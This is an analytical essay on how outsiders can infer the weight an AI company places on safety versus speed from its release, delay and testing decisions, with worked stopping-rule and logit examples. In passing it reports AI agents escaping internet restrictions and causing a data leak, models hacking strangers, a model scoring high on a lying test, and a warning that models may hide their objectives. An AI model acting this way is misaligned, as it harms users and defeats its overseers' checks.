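# Inferring how an AI company weighs safety against speed from its release decisions

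## What a release decision could reveal about a company's priorities

An AI company decides how long to test each new model before releasing it. Longer testing lowers the chance that the model will do harm once people use it, but delays the revenue and the lead over rivals that the release would bring. Outsiders seldom see how a company weighs safety against speed, so journalists, researchers and regulators often infer its priorities from its release decisions. If a company releases a model after six weeks of testing when it could have taken seven, what can an observer conclude about how much it cares about safety?

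A release decision could reveal something about a company's priorities, though less than one might think. The company could have released after five weeks but released after six, so it thought the sixth week was worth the wait and the seventh was not. If an observer knew the cost of waiting and the expected harm avoided for each week, these two choices would set a lower and an upper limit on the company's safety weight, λ. This is how many dollars of its own gain the company gives up to avoid one dollar of expected harm to others. The cost of waiting is what the company loses, in revenue and position, by releasing a week later. The expected harm avoided is the fall in the probability of a harmful event that a week of further work brings, times the size of the harm.

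The observer usually knows neither figure, so the six-week release could come from a company that cares little about harm to others or from one that cares a great deal but expected a seventh week of tests to find nothing. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed the concern that the company was putting speed before safety. That concern may well have been right, but the shorter tests do not establish it, since a company might also shorten its tests after learning to run them faster.

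### Why observers look at choices

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, which means working out what someone values from what they chose when they had other options. The idea came out of a long dispute about evidence. According to Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, economists of the 1870s explained purchases by the pleasure that goods give, which nobody could observe. Their successors in the 1930s replaced amounts of pleasure with rankings of better and worse, but the rankings were still in the buyer's head. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed to build the theory on purchases instead.

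*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), a modern survey, describes how a shopper who picks one basket of goods when she could have had another, for example because the other cost less, "reveals her preference" for the basket she took. Samuelson added a test of consistency, by which the same shopper should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Ten years later, he described the buyer as a "guinea-pig" whose market behaviour reveals a pattern of preference, "if there is such a consistent pattern". That condition matters for AI companies too, because a company's decisions may not follow a single exchange rate between safety and speed.

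Samuelson had hoped to do without mental states altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not go that far, and one argument against doing so is that many choices depend on beliefs. Someone choosing between two pieces of candy may simply like one better, but someone choosing a university acts on beliefs about where each option will lead, and an observer who does not know those beliefs cannot infer the preference from the choice. Releasing a model is much more like choosing a university. A company's choices are also harder to interpret than a shopper's, because an observer can see the prices in a shop but not what the company would lose by delaying a release for a week.

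According to the encyclopedia, philosophers who treat preferences as states of mind deny that institutions have them, but allow that an institution's behaviour may still be interpreted as choice. On that reading, a safety weight describes a pattern in a company's decisions. It is useful if it helps to explain those decisions and predict new ones, even if no one at the company has it in mind.

Observers of AI companies look at conduct because announcing that safety comes first costs a company almost nothing, while holding back a finished model for a month costs it sales. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the companies' published safety frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Even a published threshold does not always prevent a release. According to Model Republic's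 *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9% on MASK, a test of whether models lie, although this was well over xAI's own limit. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* added that putting this into practice is harder. Such cases make it attractive to hold, as Interconnects' commentary on openness in AI, *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, does, that companies state their priorities through their actions.

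Actions still need interpreting, and quick interpretations do not last. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in its own framework. The same week, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had publicly been the more cautious of the two. Two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work with Anthropic's promise of 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. The two companies may have traded priorities within a summer, but they were also judging different models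 on different evidence. Fewer interventions also need not mean less safety if those removed were false alarms.

### Two meanings of a company's "true weighting"

Even if the observer knew all the figures, the question of how a company truly weighs safety would still be ambiguous. It could refer to the trade-off the company would make without pressure from rivals, investors and governments (its unpressured weight), or to the trade-off it makes in its actual circumstances (its weight in practice).

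The weight a company puts on safety in practice can differ from the weight its managers would choose without outside pressure. Suppose that, without such pressure, the managers of the company that tested for six weeks would give up two dollars of the company's gain to spare others one dollar of expected harm, which is a weight of two. A seventh week of testing would cost fifty cents in lost sales for each dollar of expected harm avoided, so they would choose to wait. But a loan falls due at the end of the sixth week, and the lender will take over the company unless the model is on sale by then, so they release it. An observer who weighs the decision only against the lost sales would conclude that the company would not give up even fifty cents to avoid a dollar of harm, and would put its weight in practice below one half.

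Neither number is a mistake. An observer who learns of the loan can count losing the company as one of the harms of waiting, and the release is then consistent with a weight of two. Which weight the observer infers depends on whether they treat the pressure as one of the harms the company faced or as part of how the company behaves. A rival's launch can create the same kind of pressure as the loan, and *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes an economic model of such pressure.

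Pressure can also raise the weight a company gives safety in practice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two developers. The "rushed reasonable developer" shares the observer's values and beliefs but is moving faster than it would like. The other gives the risks much less priority, and makes concessions because people who do care about them have leverage over it, such as employees who can threaten to quit. If those employees left, the second developer would drift towards the lower weight it would give safety without pressure, whereas the rushed developer would act more safely if the pressure on it lifted.

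The observer's purpose determines which weight to look for. The weight in practice is better for predicting when the company will release its next model under similar conditions, because the lender will probably still be pressing it. That forecast can go badly wrong if conditions change. The unpressured weight is better for judging the character of the people in charge, since we commonly blame people less for what circumstances forced on them, though a critic may fairly ask whether they chose to take the loan. Someone writing rules needs both. The weight in practice indicates how much harm the company will leave others to bear if no rule stops it, and the difference between the weights indicates what sort of rule would help. A common testing period should appeal to managers who would wait if their rivals also had to, but managers with a low unpressured weight will look for ways around it,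 so the regulator will need to budget for inspections.

Companies make a similar distinction themselves. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy separates the measures Anthropic commits to alone from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take, and that some of the industry-wide recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old version. By July, the contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly want AI companies to agree on shared limits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展*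 (2026), they argue that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

In all of this, the company is claiming that it would be safer if other companies were. That may be true, but a company that would give safety little weight even without competitive pressure would say the same thing, and outsiders can't observe how either kind of company would act without competitors.

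### The decisions between training and withdrawal

A list of release dates would not show delays earlier in a model's development, when a company decides whether to start or continue training. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, by six weeks for a new frontier model, and said that no safety accident had prompted the delay. OpenAI disclosed that in September 2026 it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable model, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, reports that the pause followed a series of incidents. In one, an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

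Internal deployment follows training and is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The company already benefits at this stage because its engineers can use the model to write code and run experiments. It also faces risks, such as the model acting against instructions on the company's own systems. Outsiders see little of this stage, and it can make a public delay look like a greater sacrifice than it was. For example, a company that starts using a model internally in the second week and sells it in the seventh has had the benefits of internal use for those five weeks.

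The company may next choose a limited release, which gives access only to selected customers or partners. This is partly a way of learning, since a month with fifty customers can expose faults that no test found. The company is therefore seldom choosing simply between releasing now and releasing later. General release opens the model to the public, though not necessarily everywhere at once. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by four companies to find how often models reached those markets late or not at all. Finally, a company can withdraw a model it has already released.

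The losses from waiting and the expected harm from proceeding differ at each stage, and a company might be slow at one stage and quick at another. An observer therefore has to specify which decision they are drawing conclusions from. "The company delayed its model" could mean that it paused training, which set back everything after it, or that it kept access limited for a few more weeks while its largest customers were already paying.

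### Approximately the best choice

Inferring a company's priorities from a decision requires an assumption that connects the two. If companies released models at random or out of confusion, the six-week release would not be evidence about λ. The usual assumption, called approximate optimality, is that a decision-maker usually picks the option that best serves its own aims given its beliefs, with limited random error. A company that puts no weight on harm to others can fully satisfy this assumption.

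The economist Hal Varian argued in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (1990) that exact optimisation is hardly worth testing, because firms are very unlikely to maximise profits exactly and "nearly optimizing behavior" is just as good for most purposes. He proposed measuring a departure from exact optimisation by how much the chooser loses, such as the percentage of extra profit a firm could have made by choosing differently, and suggested 5% as a reasonable line between small and large departures.

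A company may release a model three weeks earlier than the weight we suppose it gives safety would imply and still be close to its best choice, if those three weeks made little difference to anything it cared about. For the same reason, a decision between two nearly equal options reveals little about the company's priorities, because a small error could have changed the choice. A decision is informative when the wrong option would have been much worse by the company's own standards.

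To interpret a release decision, an observer must know the company's options, beliefs and costs, and who made the decision. The relevant options are those the company thought it had. In the economist's model, as the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes it, constraints and beliefs determine which actions are available, and the chooser takes the one it ranks highest. Getting the options wrong can reverse the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange; someone who saw only the refusal might decide that she dislikes apples. The relevant beliefs are those the company held at the time about what a seventh week would find, whatever later turned out to be true. Its costs include lost position, lost sales and any private obligation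 like the loan. The chief executive, a safety committee or somebody outside the company may have made the decision. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post that draws on reporting by The Verge, describes two cases of outside involvement from 2026: OpenAI confined GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the request of the Trump administration, and Anthropic pulled its Fable model in response to the government. A safety weight calculated from either decision would reflect the government's priorities at least as much as the company's.

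## Compiling the record of releases and delays

To calculate a safety weight, an observer needs a list of decisions, ideally with one entry for every decision and the same details for every company. News coverage makes a poor list because it favours releases that went wrong and delays that companies wanted to publicise.

### What to write down for each decision

Each entry starts with the date on which the model was ready. For the company that tested for six weeks, this is the day testing began, but people at the company could reasonably pick different days, such as when training ended, when customers would have paid for the model, or when the safety staff had no more objections. The end of training is the best choice for comparing companies. Safety staff at a careless company stop objecting sooner, so counting from that day would make careless and careful companies both seem to release their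 models almost immediately.

The entry then needs separate dates for the announcement, first use inside the company, limited release and general release. An observer who took the announcement for the release would miss the wait between them. For example, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, and the model topped a benchmark index, but the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet.

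The options open to the company belong in the entry because they determine how much it gave up with its decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government barred everyone who was not a US national from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A day later Anthropic suspended both for all users. The order explains why foreigners lost access. Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too only if it could have sorted its users by nationality in a day, and an entry that read only "withdrawn, June 2026" would omit whether it had that option.

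The observer should copy the company's stated reason word for word and record its date, because companies sometimes give a different reason later and paraphrases can change the meaning. For example, some outlets described Anthropic's November 2026 delay as a delay to training, and others as a delay to release. Test results count only if the company had them when it decided. The entry should also note how far ahead of or behind its rivals the company was that week, because a company that is months ahead loses less by waiting than one whose competitor has just launched something better.

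Anthropic's Mythos-class models make a useful trial entry because the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supplied some of the dates. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic first had the models in February 2026. Anthropic let only a small group of partners use them for cyber defence until June, then released them generally once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei thought the wait had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

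The entry now has dates, a reason, an option Anthropic turned down and a rough idea of where rivals stood. It still needs what Anthropic knew about its safeguards each month, because the company repeatedly decided to keep waiting during the four-month delay. In April, it may have expected the work to take two more months and accepted that, or it may have expected two more weeks and been wrong. Knowingly accepting two more months would have been a much larger deliberate sacrifice. Amodei's dates also describe a class of models, so the model released to the public in June may not be exactly the one Anthropic had in February.

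### What outsiders cannot see

Amodei gave the February date in October, while answering a critic. Outsiders usually learn when a model was ready only if the company tells them, and a company has more reason to disclose a long delay for safety than a hurried release. An observer who uses only the entries with complete dates will therefore tend to overestimate how patient companies are.

Internal deployment occasionally leaves traces. At the end of November 2026, MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) described a flaw that Anthropic's model had discovered in software underlying most servers. Readers could conclude that the model existed and was already doing security work, but not for how long. OpenAI has given some idea of the scale of its internal use. According to Fortune (2026), its AI agents add over three days' worth of research to each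 day its human staff put in.

A company gives up less by delaying a public release if it uses the model internally in the meantime, so an observer who assumes the model sat idle will overestimate how much weight the company gives to safety. A model tested for six weeks before public release may also not have been tested at all before the company's engineers started using it.

Models that a company drops without announcement can skew the record in either direction. Suppose a company trains ten models and quietly abandons two because they failed safety tests. Outsiders see eight releases and no cancellations, and they will underestimate the weight the company gives to safety because the two decisions that showed the most restraint are missing. If the company instead abandons three models, two because they cost too much to run and one because it failed safety tests, and announces only the one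 that failed, outsiders will think it cancels models only for safety. Observers can't correct for this without knowing how many models the company trained, but they can work out how much their estimate would change if one or two decisions were missing.

### Delays in Europe

GovAI has built a systematic record of one kind of delay, in which a model reaches the EU or the UK later than the United States, or never. Its researchers listed 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

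The dataset has 68 delays and non-releases. GovAI seems to have counted the two markets separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, for a total of roughly 68. If so, a model that reached both markets late counts twice, and fewer than 68 models were involved. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the cases mainly to regulation. It attributes nine of the remaining 12 mainly to other causes, including shortages of computing power, limited language support and broader doubts about whether the product was ready.

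The regulation in question was mostly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a point Figueiredo (2026) stressed in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had been in force for only the last ten months of the period.

Very few of these delays could have been about safety. GovAI does not list safety as a cause, though it may have counted some safety concerns as product readiness. Even if all 12 delays that GovAI did not attribute to regulation were about safety, they would make up less than a fifth of the 68 delays and under 2% of the 750 occasions for delay (375 releases in two markets).

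A company that delays a release because a regulator might fine it is protecting itself, and it would do so even if it put no weight on harm to others. This is true even if data protection counts as a kind of safety because it spares people a loss of privacy. The companies' earlier release of the same models in the United States is a simpler reason to doubt that Europe's delays were about dangerous capabilities, since a model that could help someone attack a power grid would be just as dangerous there.

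Comparing Europe with the United States also misses the delays that matter most here, those that apply everywhere. If a company held a model back for four months and then released it worldwide on the same day, GovAI would record no delay. The recorded delay can also depend on the product. The web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, reached the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build on the model from the same day as American ones.

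The number of delays has generally fallen over time, and none of the models the companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026 came late to either market. GovAI attributes the decline to the companies' now mature compliance departments, their greater incentive to sell widely, and clearer rules from regulators. Fewer delays therefore need not mean that the companies have become less cautious.

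The dataset has a different purpose, so none of this is a fault in it. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, a co-author of the dataset, urging policymakers to consider delayed access when they design regulations. For someone estimating safety weights, the dataset is mainly useful as a warning that when a company keeps a model out of Europe, the most likely explanation is data protection. The observer should set such cases aside unless there is specific evidence of another explanation.

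### How long testers had

The length of testing should bear on safety much more directly. The Financial Times based its report of OpenAI's cuts to testing time on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The report's best-known comparison is between GPT-4, which had six months of testing, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Swan recounts in *Safety Versus Profits* that some of o3's testers had less than a week.

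This comparison is between the longest time that testers had with GPT-4, which Windows Central puts at "up to six months", and the shortest time that some testers had with o3. METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks with o3. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before its release, and invited safety researchers to apply for access (Fortune, 2024). The testing of o3 lasted days, weeks or months, depending on whose access an observer counts.

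The observer also has to ask which version people tested. METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before the model was final. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the finished product. METR's three weeks of testing count in full if OpenAI was right, but for less if the model had changed in some way that mattered.

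Still, the reports contain some evidence that more testing time would have been worthwhile. According to Windows Central, GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work, which a week of testing at the same pace would have missed. METR warned that more thorough evaluation of o3 and the smaller o4-mini would probably reveal further capabilities or signs of risk. This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI cut the time because it expected more testing to find nothing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because testers may have become much faster since GPT-4, and a further discovery prevents harm only if the company acts on it.

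Windows Central recounts a 2024 report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party for another model, GPT-4o, before its safety team had run the tests. OpenAI could still have cancelled the party, so the invitations don't prove that the launch date was fixed. If it was, the decision to examine would be the choice of that date, because the last day of testing wouldn't show when the company decided that more testing wasn't worth the delay.

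For each model, the record should state who tested it, for how long, on which version, what they found and whether their findings could still have changed the release date. It should also include any reason people gave for the hurry. For o3, the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

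Much of this information should be in the model's safety document, usually called a system card or model card, but companies sometimes publish it late or not at all. Swan reports that Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model to the public, that xAI had still not published one for Grok 3, and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model "cutting edge". xAI released its next model, Grok 4, without a card in July 2025 and published one in August.

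A missing card does not prove that the company ran no tests. Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro in good time and been slow to write up the results. Companies also fall behind on paperwork that the law requires. In 2026 AIAL, a Dublin research group, looked for the summaries of training data that the EU obliges companies to publish. It assessed 39 public summaries and found that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

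A late card shows that the company was unwilling to hold the release until outsiders could check its tests, and the record should note this separately. The test results should stay blank until the card appears, because assuming the worst would be guessing, and leaving the model out would excuse the company for the delay. The record could also penalise openness, since a company that publishes two hundred pages about its risks gives critics much more to quote than one that publishes nothing.

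### Choosing cases before seeing where they point

In October 2026 Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, each listed things Anthropic had done in the past year and came to opposite conclusions. The argument began over a draft federal bill on AI safety that leaked after Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and named nine acts, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists.

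Four of Calvin's objections were about building more powerful AI. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let its model Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on computing to speed up its research. Calvin also objected to two policy changes. The company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop alone if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and it had added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment.

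The other three were things Anthropic had said or proposed. It had blamed incidents in which Claude hacked strangers on a misconfiguration rather than on the model's goals, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

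Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost. Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, held back Mythos, published an essay of policy proposals, and clashed with the Department of War over military use of its models. It had also backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, published extensive safety reports, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He believed these decisions far outweighed Calvin's list.

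He also answered Calvin's points, saying that the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude in research were ordinary business and predated his call in September for the industry to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had already defended the bill, writing that the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly against a dangerous model and that it planned to revise the language on state law. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

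Even if both lists are accurate, they are weak evidence of how much weight Anthropic gives safety, because each man chose cases that supported his view. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions a year in which safety competes with gain. A critic can find nine bad decisions even if the company takes the safer option in 190 of them, and the chief executive can find nine good ones even if it takes the safer option in only ten. With only nine cases from each man, a reader couldn't tell which of these two records the company had.

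Amodei had a good reason to concentrate on decisions in which Anthropic gave something up, since almost any company will choose safety when it sacrifices nothing. But an observer would also need to know how much Anthropic gave up and what else the decisions achieved. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a great deal, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to make several of the decisions.

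An observer can avoid hand-picking evidence by writing down which decisions will count before looking at any of them. For example, they could take every model, from any company, that ranked in the top ten on an outside index during a fixed two-year period, and record each decision to release, limit, delay or withdraw it. They would add every pause or cancellation that a company announced in the same period, since a cancelled model never gets a ranking. They would then have to keep all the entries, including the dull ones and those that don't fit the explanation they favor.

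This rule would exclude most of the eighteen acts. Calvin's are investments, policies and statements, not decisions about when to release a particular model. On Amodei's list, only the delay of Mythos clearly qualifies, although Anthropic made the biological safeguards a condition of releasing other models. The rule would therefore keep one of Amodei's best cases and none of Calvin's, which would be very unfair if the observer stopped there. But it would also add every other leading model that Anthropic released in the period, including any released quickly that Amodei had no reason to mention.

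Acts left out of the record may still matter a great deal to someone judging Anthropic. Giving up a commitment to stop could be more important than any single release, but it involves no delay whose harms and benefits an observer could compare.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have taken them as proof of greed. A sceptic might likewise have dismissed Amodei's list as public relations if it had come from a rival. An observer can guard against this bias by having one person fill in the entries and another judge them without seeing the companies' names. A judge who follows AI closely will recognise some of the models, but will at least have to describe them all in the same terms.

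### Sources from inside the companies

System cards are the most regular source of inside information, and a good one for what a company had found by the day of release. But the company writes the card for a model it has decided to release, so it has little reason to include the best argument for waiting. A model it abandons will usually have no card.

A company that wants to sell shares has to tell investors things it might otherwise keep private. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages were devoted to risks. In the prospectus, the company disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. It also warned that it may become less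 able to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals it intends, as they get better at concealing their objectives. These disclosures help fill two gaps in the record: how much the company uses its models internally, and how far it trusts its own tests.

Financial figures help estimate what a delay costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying one new model by a week would cost less than that in sales because customers would keep paying for older ones, though the company might also fall behind its rivals.

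Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is more reliable than a post on social media because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, though its cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. The threat of a lawsuit also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, so a warning about catastrophe is weak evidence that managers worry about it. But the wish to sell shares encourages the company to understate risks. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Plain facts about what the company does are less exposed to either pressure than its expressions of concern.

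The prospectus also contains nothing like a safety weight. In it, Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It does not specify how much each consideration counts, so managers with very different weights could all say they were striking a balance.

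None of these sources would reveal a model that a company had dropped without telling anyone, but evaluators working inside the company might. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that the leading companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Within hours, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access could find out when training ended, when engineers began to use the model, and what the tests had shown by then.

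How much outside evaluators can add to the record depends heavily on the terms of their access. In May 2026 the British defence think tank RUSI brought together about 40 experts to discuss what access these evaluators need. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes the existing arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on the companies, with no shared definition even of "access". If a company can dismiss its evaluators or decide what they publish, it can still choose which delays the public hears about. For estimating safety weights, the most useful thing evaluators could publish is a dated list of every large model that finished training, with a line on what happened to each. Even if they published it a year late to protect commercial secrets, the list would show how many models had not been released.

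## Calculating a weight from the decisions

An observer with a record of the company's decisions can turn each one into a limit on its safety weight. Suppose for now that the observer knows the loss from waiting and the expected harm avoided for every week.

### The stopping rule

At the end of each week of testing, the company can release the model or test for another week. Waiting another week has a cost of C and avoids an expected harm of B. A company with a safety weight of λ values avoiding that harm at λB, so it should keep testing while λB is greater than C and release the model once λB falls below C.

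An observer can use the rule to infer λ from the company's decisions. If the company tests for another week, λ is at least C/B, and if it releases the model, λ is at most C/B. This ratio is the week's break-even weight, at which the company would be indifferent between testing and releasing.

Suppose a company released its model after six weeks of testing. A disaster caused by the model would cost other people $20 billion. The probability of a disaster was 4.0% after four weeks of testing, 2.4% after five and 1.5% after six, and would have been 1.0% after seven. Each week of waiting cost the company $150 million.

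| Further week | Fall in probability | Expected harm avoided | Break-even weight | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1.6 points | $320m | 0.47 | Tested |
| Sixth | 0.9 points | $180m | 0.83 | Tested |
| Seventh | 0.5 points | $100m | 1.50 | Released instead |

The company tested for a sixth week, so λ is at least 0.83, which makes the fifth week's lower limit of 0.47 redundant. It declined to test for a seventh week, so λ is at most 1.5, giving 0.83 ≤ λ ≤ 1.5. A company that counted a dollar of harm to others the same as a dollar of its own losses would have a weight of 1, and would also have released after six weeks. With a weight of 0.5 it would have released after five weeks, and with a weight of 2 it would have tested for at least seven.

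Looking one week ahead is enough here because each week avoids less harm than the one before and costs the same. If the seventh week is not worth its cost, the eighth will not be either. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) makes a similar assumption in a formal model of competing developers, where harm falls with development time, fastest early on.

The assumption can fail, for example when outside testers are due to report on a fixed date. Suppose their report is due in the eighth week, and waiting that week would avoid $150 million in harm. Waiting through both the seventh and eighth weeks would then avoid $250 million in harm at a cost of $300 million. The company turned down both weeks by releasing after six, so the upper limit on λ falls from 1.5 to 1.2. An observer who did not know about the report would still put the limit at 1.5.

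In Qi's model the weight λ belongs to an imaginary social planner, while the companies care only about profit. Giving the weight to a single company without rivals, and solving for it at the moment of release, gives

λ = (r·v − v′) / (r·h − h′)

Here v is what the model would earn if released now, h is the harm it would do, r is the rate at which the company discounts the future, and v′ and h′ are the rates at which v and h change as testing continues. As in the weekly version, the numerator is the cost of waiting and the denominator is the harm avoided. The formula also includes two smaller effects. Waiting may improve the product, which lowers the cost of waiting, and it postpones any remaining harm.

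### From one decision to several

Limits like these treat every choice as exactly the best one, so a single mistake by the company can put a limit in the wrong place. An observer with several decisions can instead ask how probable the whole record would be under each possible weight. This requires a rule for how often the company makes mistakes, and economists often use the logit choice rule:

probability of testing another week = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λB − C)/s))

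The noise scale, s, is an amount of money that sets how large the difference between waiting and releasing must be before the company reliably acts on it. If the two options are equally good for the company, counting harm at its own weight, it waits half the time. With a noise scale of $50 million, it waits 73% of the time when waiting would leave it $50 million better off by that same count, and 95% of the time when waiting would leave it $150 million better off.

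The economist John Rust had to add this kind of noise when he studied a similar decision about buses. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), he examined ten years of monthly decisions by Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could pay to replace a bus's engine or keep the old one and risk a breakdown. Operations researchers already knew how to calculate the best time to replace a machine from its costs. Rust worked on what he called the "inverse" problem, inferring the costs as Zurcher saw them from when he replaced the engines.

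In the simplest version of Rust's model, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage. But he replaced one after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300. Rust assumed the difference came from things Zurcher knew that were missing from the data, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a workshop with no free bays. He treated these as random costs that only Zurcher could see, which led him to the logit formula.

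Likewise, some of what an observer of an AI company records as noise will be error, and some will be good reasons that the company kept to itself. The formula is the same in both cases, but a large noise scale is a criticism of the company only when the noise comes from error.

Suppose the company in the example later faces two more choices, on other models, with waiting still at $150 million a week. One further week would avoid $60 million of expected harm and the other $240 million. The company refuses both. With a noise scale of $50 million, the probabilities of its five choices under two candidate weights are:

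| Expected harm avoided | What the company did | Probability if λ = 1 | Probability if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320m | Tested | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| $180m | Tested | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| $100m | Released | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| $60m | Released | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| $240m | Released | 0.14 | 0.65 |

If the errors are independent, the observer can multiply the probabilities in each column. The first four choices together have a probability of about 0.39 if λ is 1 and 0.10 if it is 0.5, so they favour a weight of 1 by about 3.8 to 1. The fifth choice would be a surprising mistake for a company with a weight of 1. Including it shifts the odds to about 1.2 to 1 in favour of 0.5 and lowers the best-fitting weight from about 1.2 to about 0.7. The fifth choice is also hard to reconcile with the second, because the company refused a week worth more than the one it had accepted at the same cost.

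Odds of 1.2 to 1 are almost no evidence. Even with five choices and every figure known exactly, the observer can't tell whether this company values a dollar of harm to others at a dollar or at fifty cents.

The odds also depend on the noise scale. At $25 million, the first four choices would favour a weight of 1 by about 14 to 1, but at $200 million by only 1.5 to 1. An observer can estimate the noise scale from the same decisions by finding the value that makes them most probable, but five choices are far too few to estimate both the scale and the weight with any confidence. Reporting the result for several noise scales is better than picking one.

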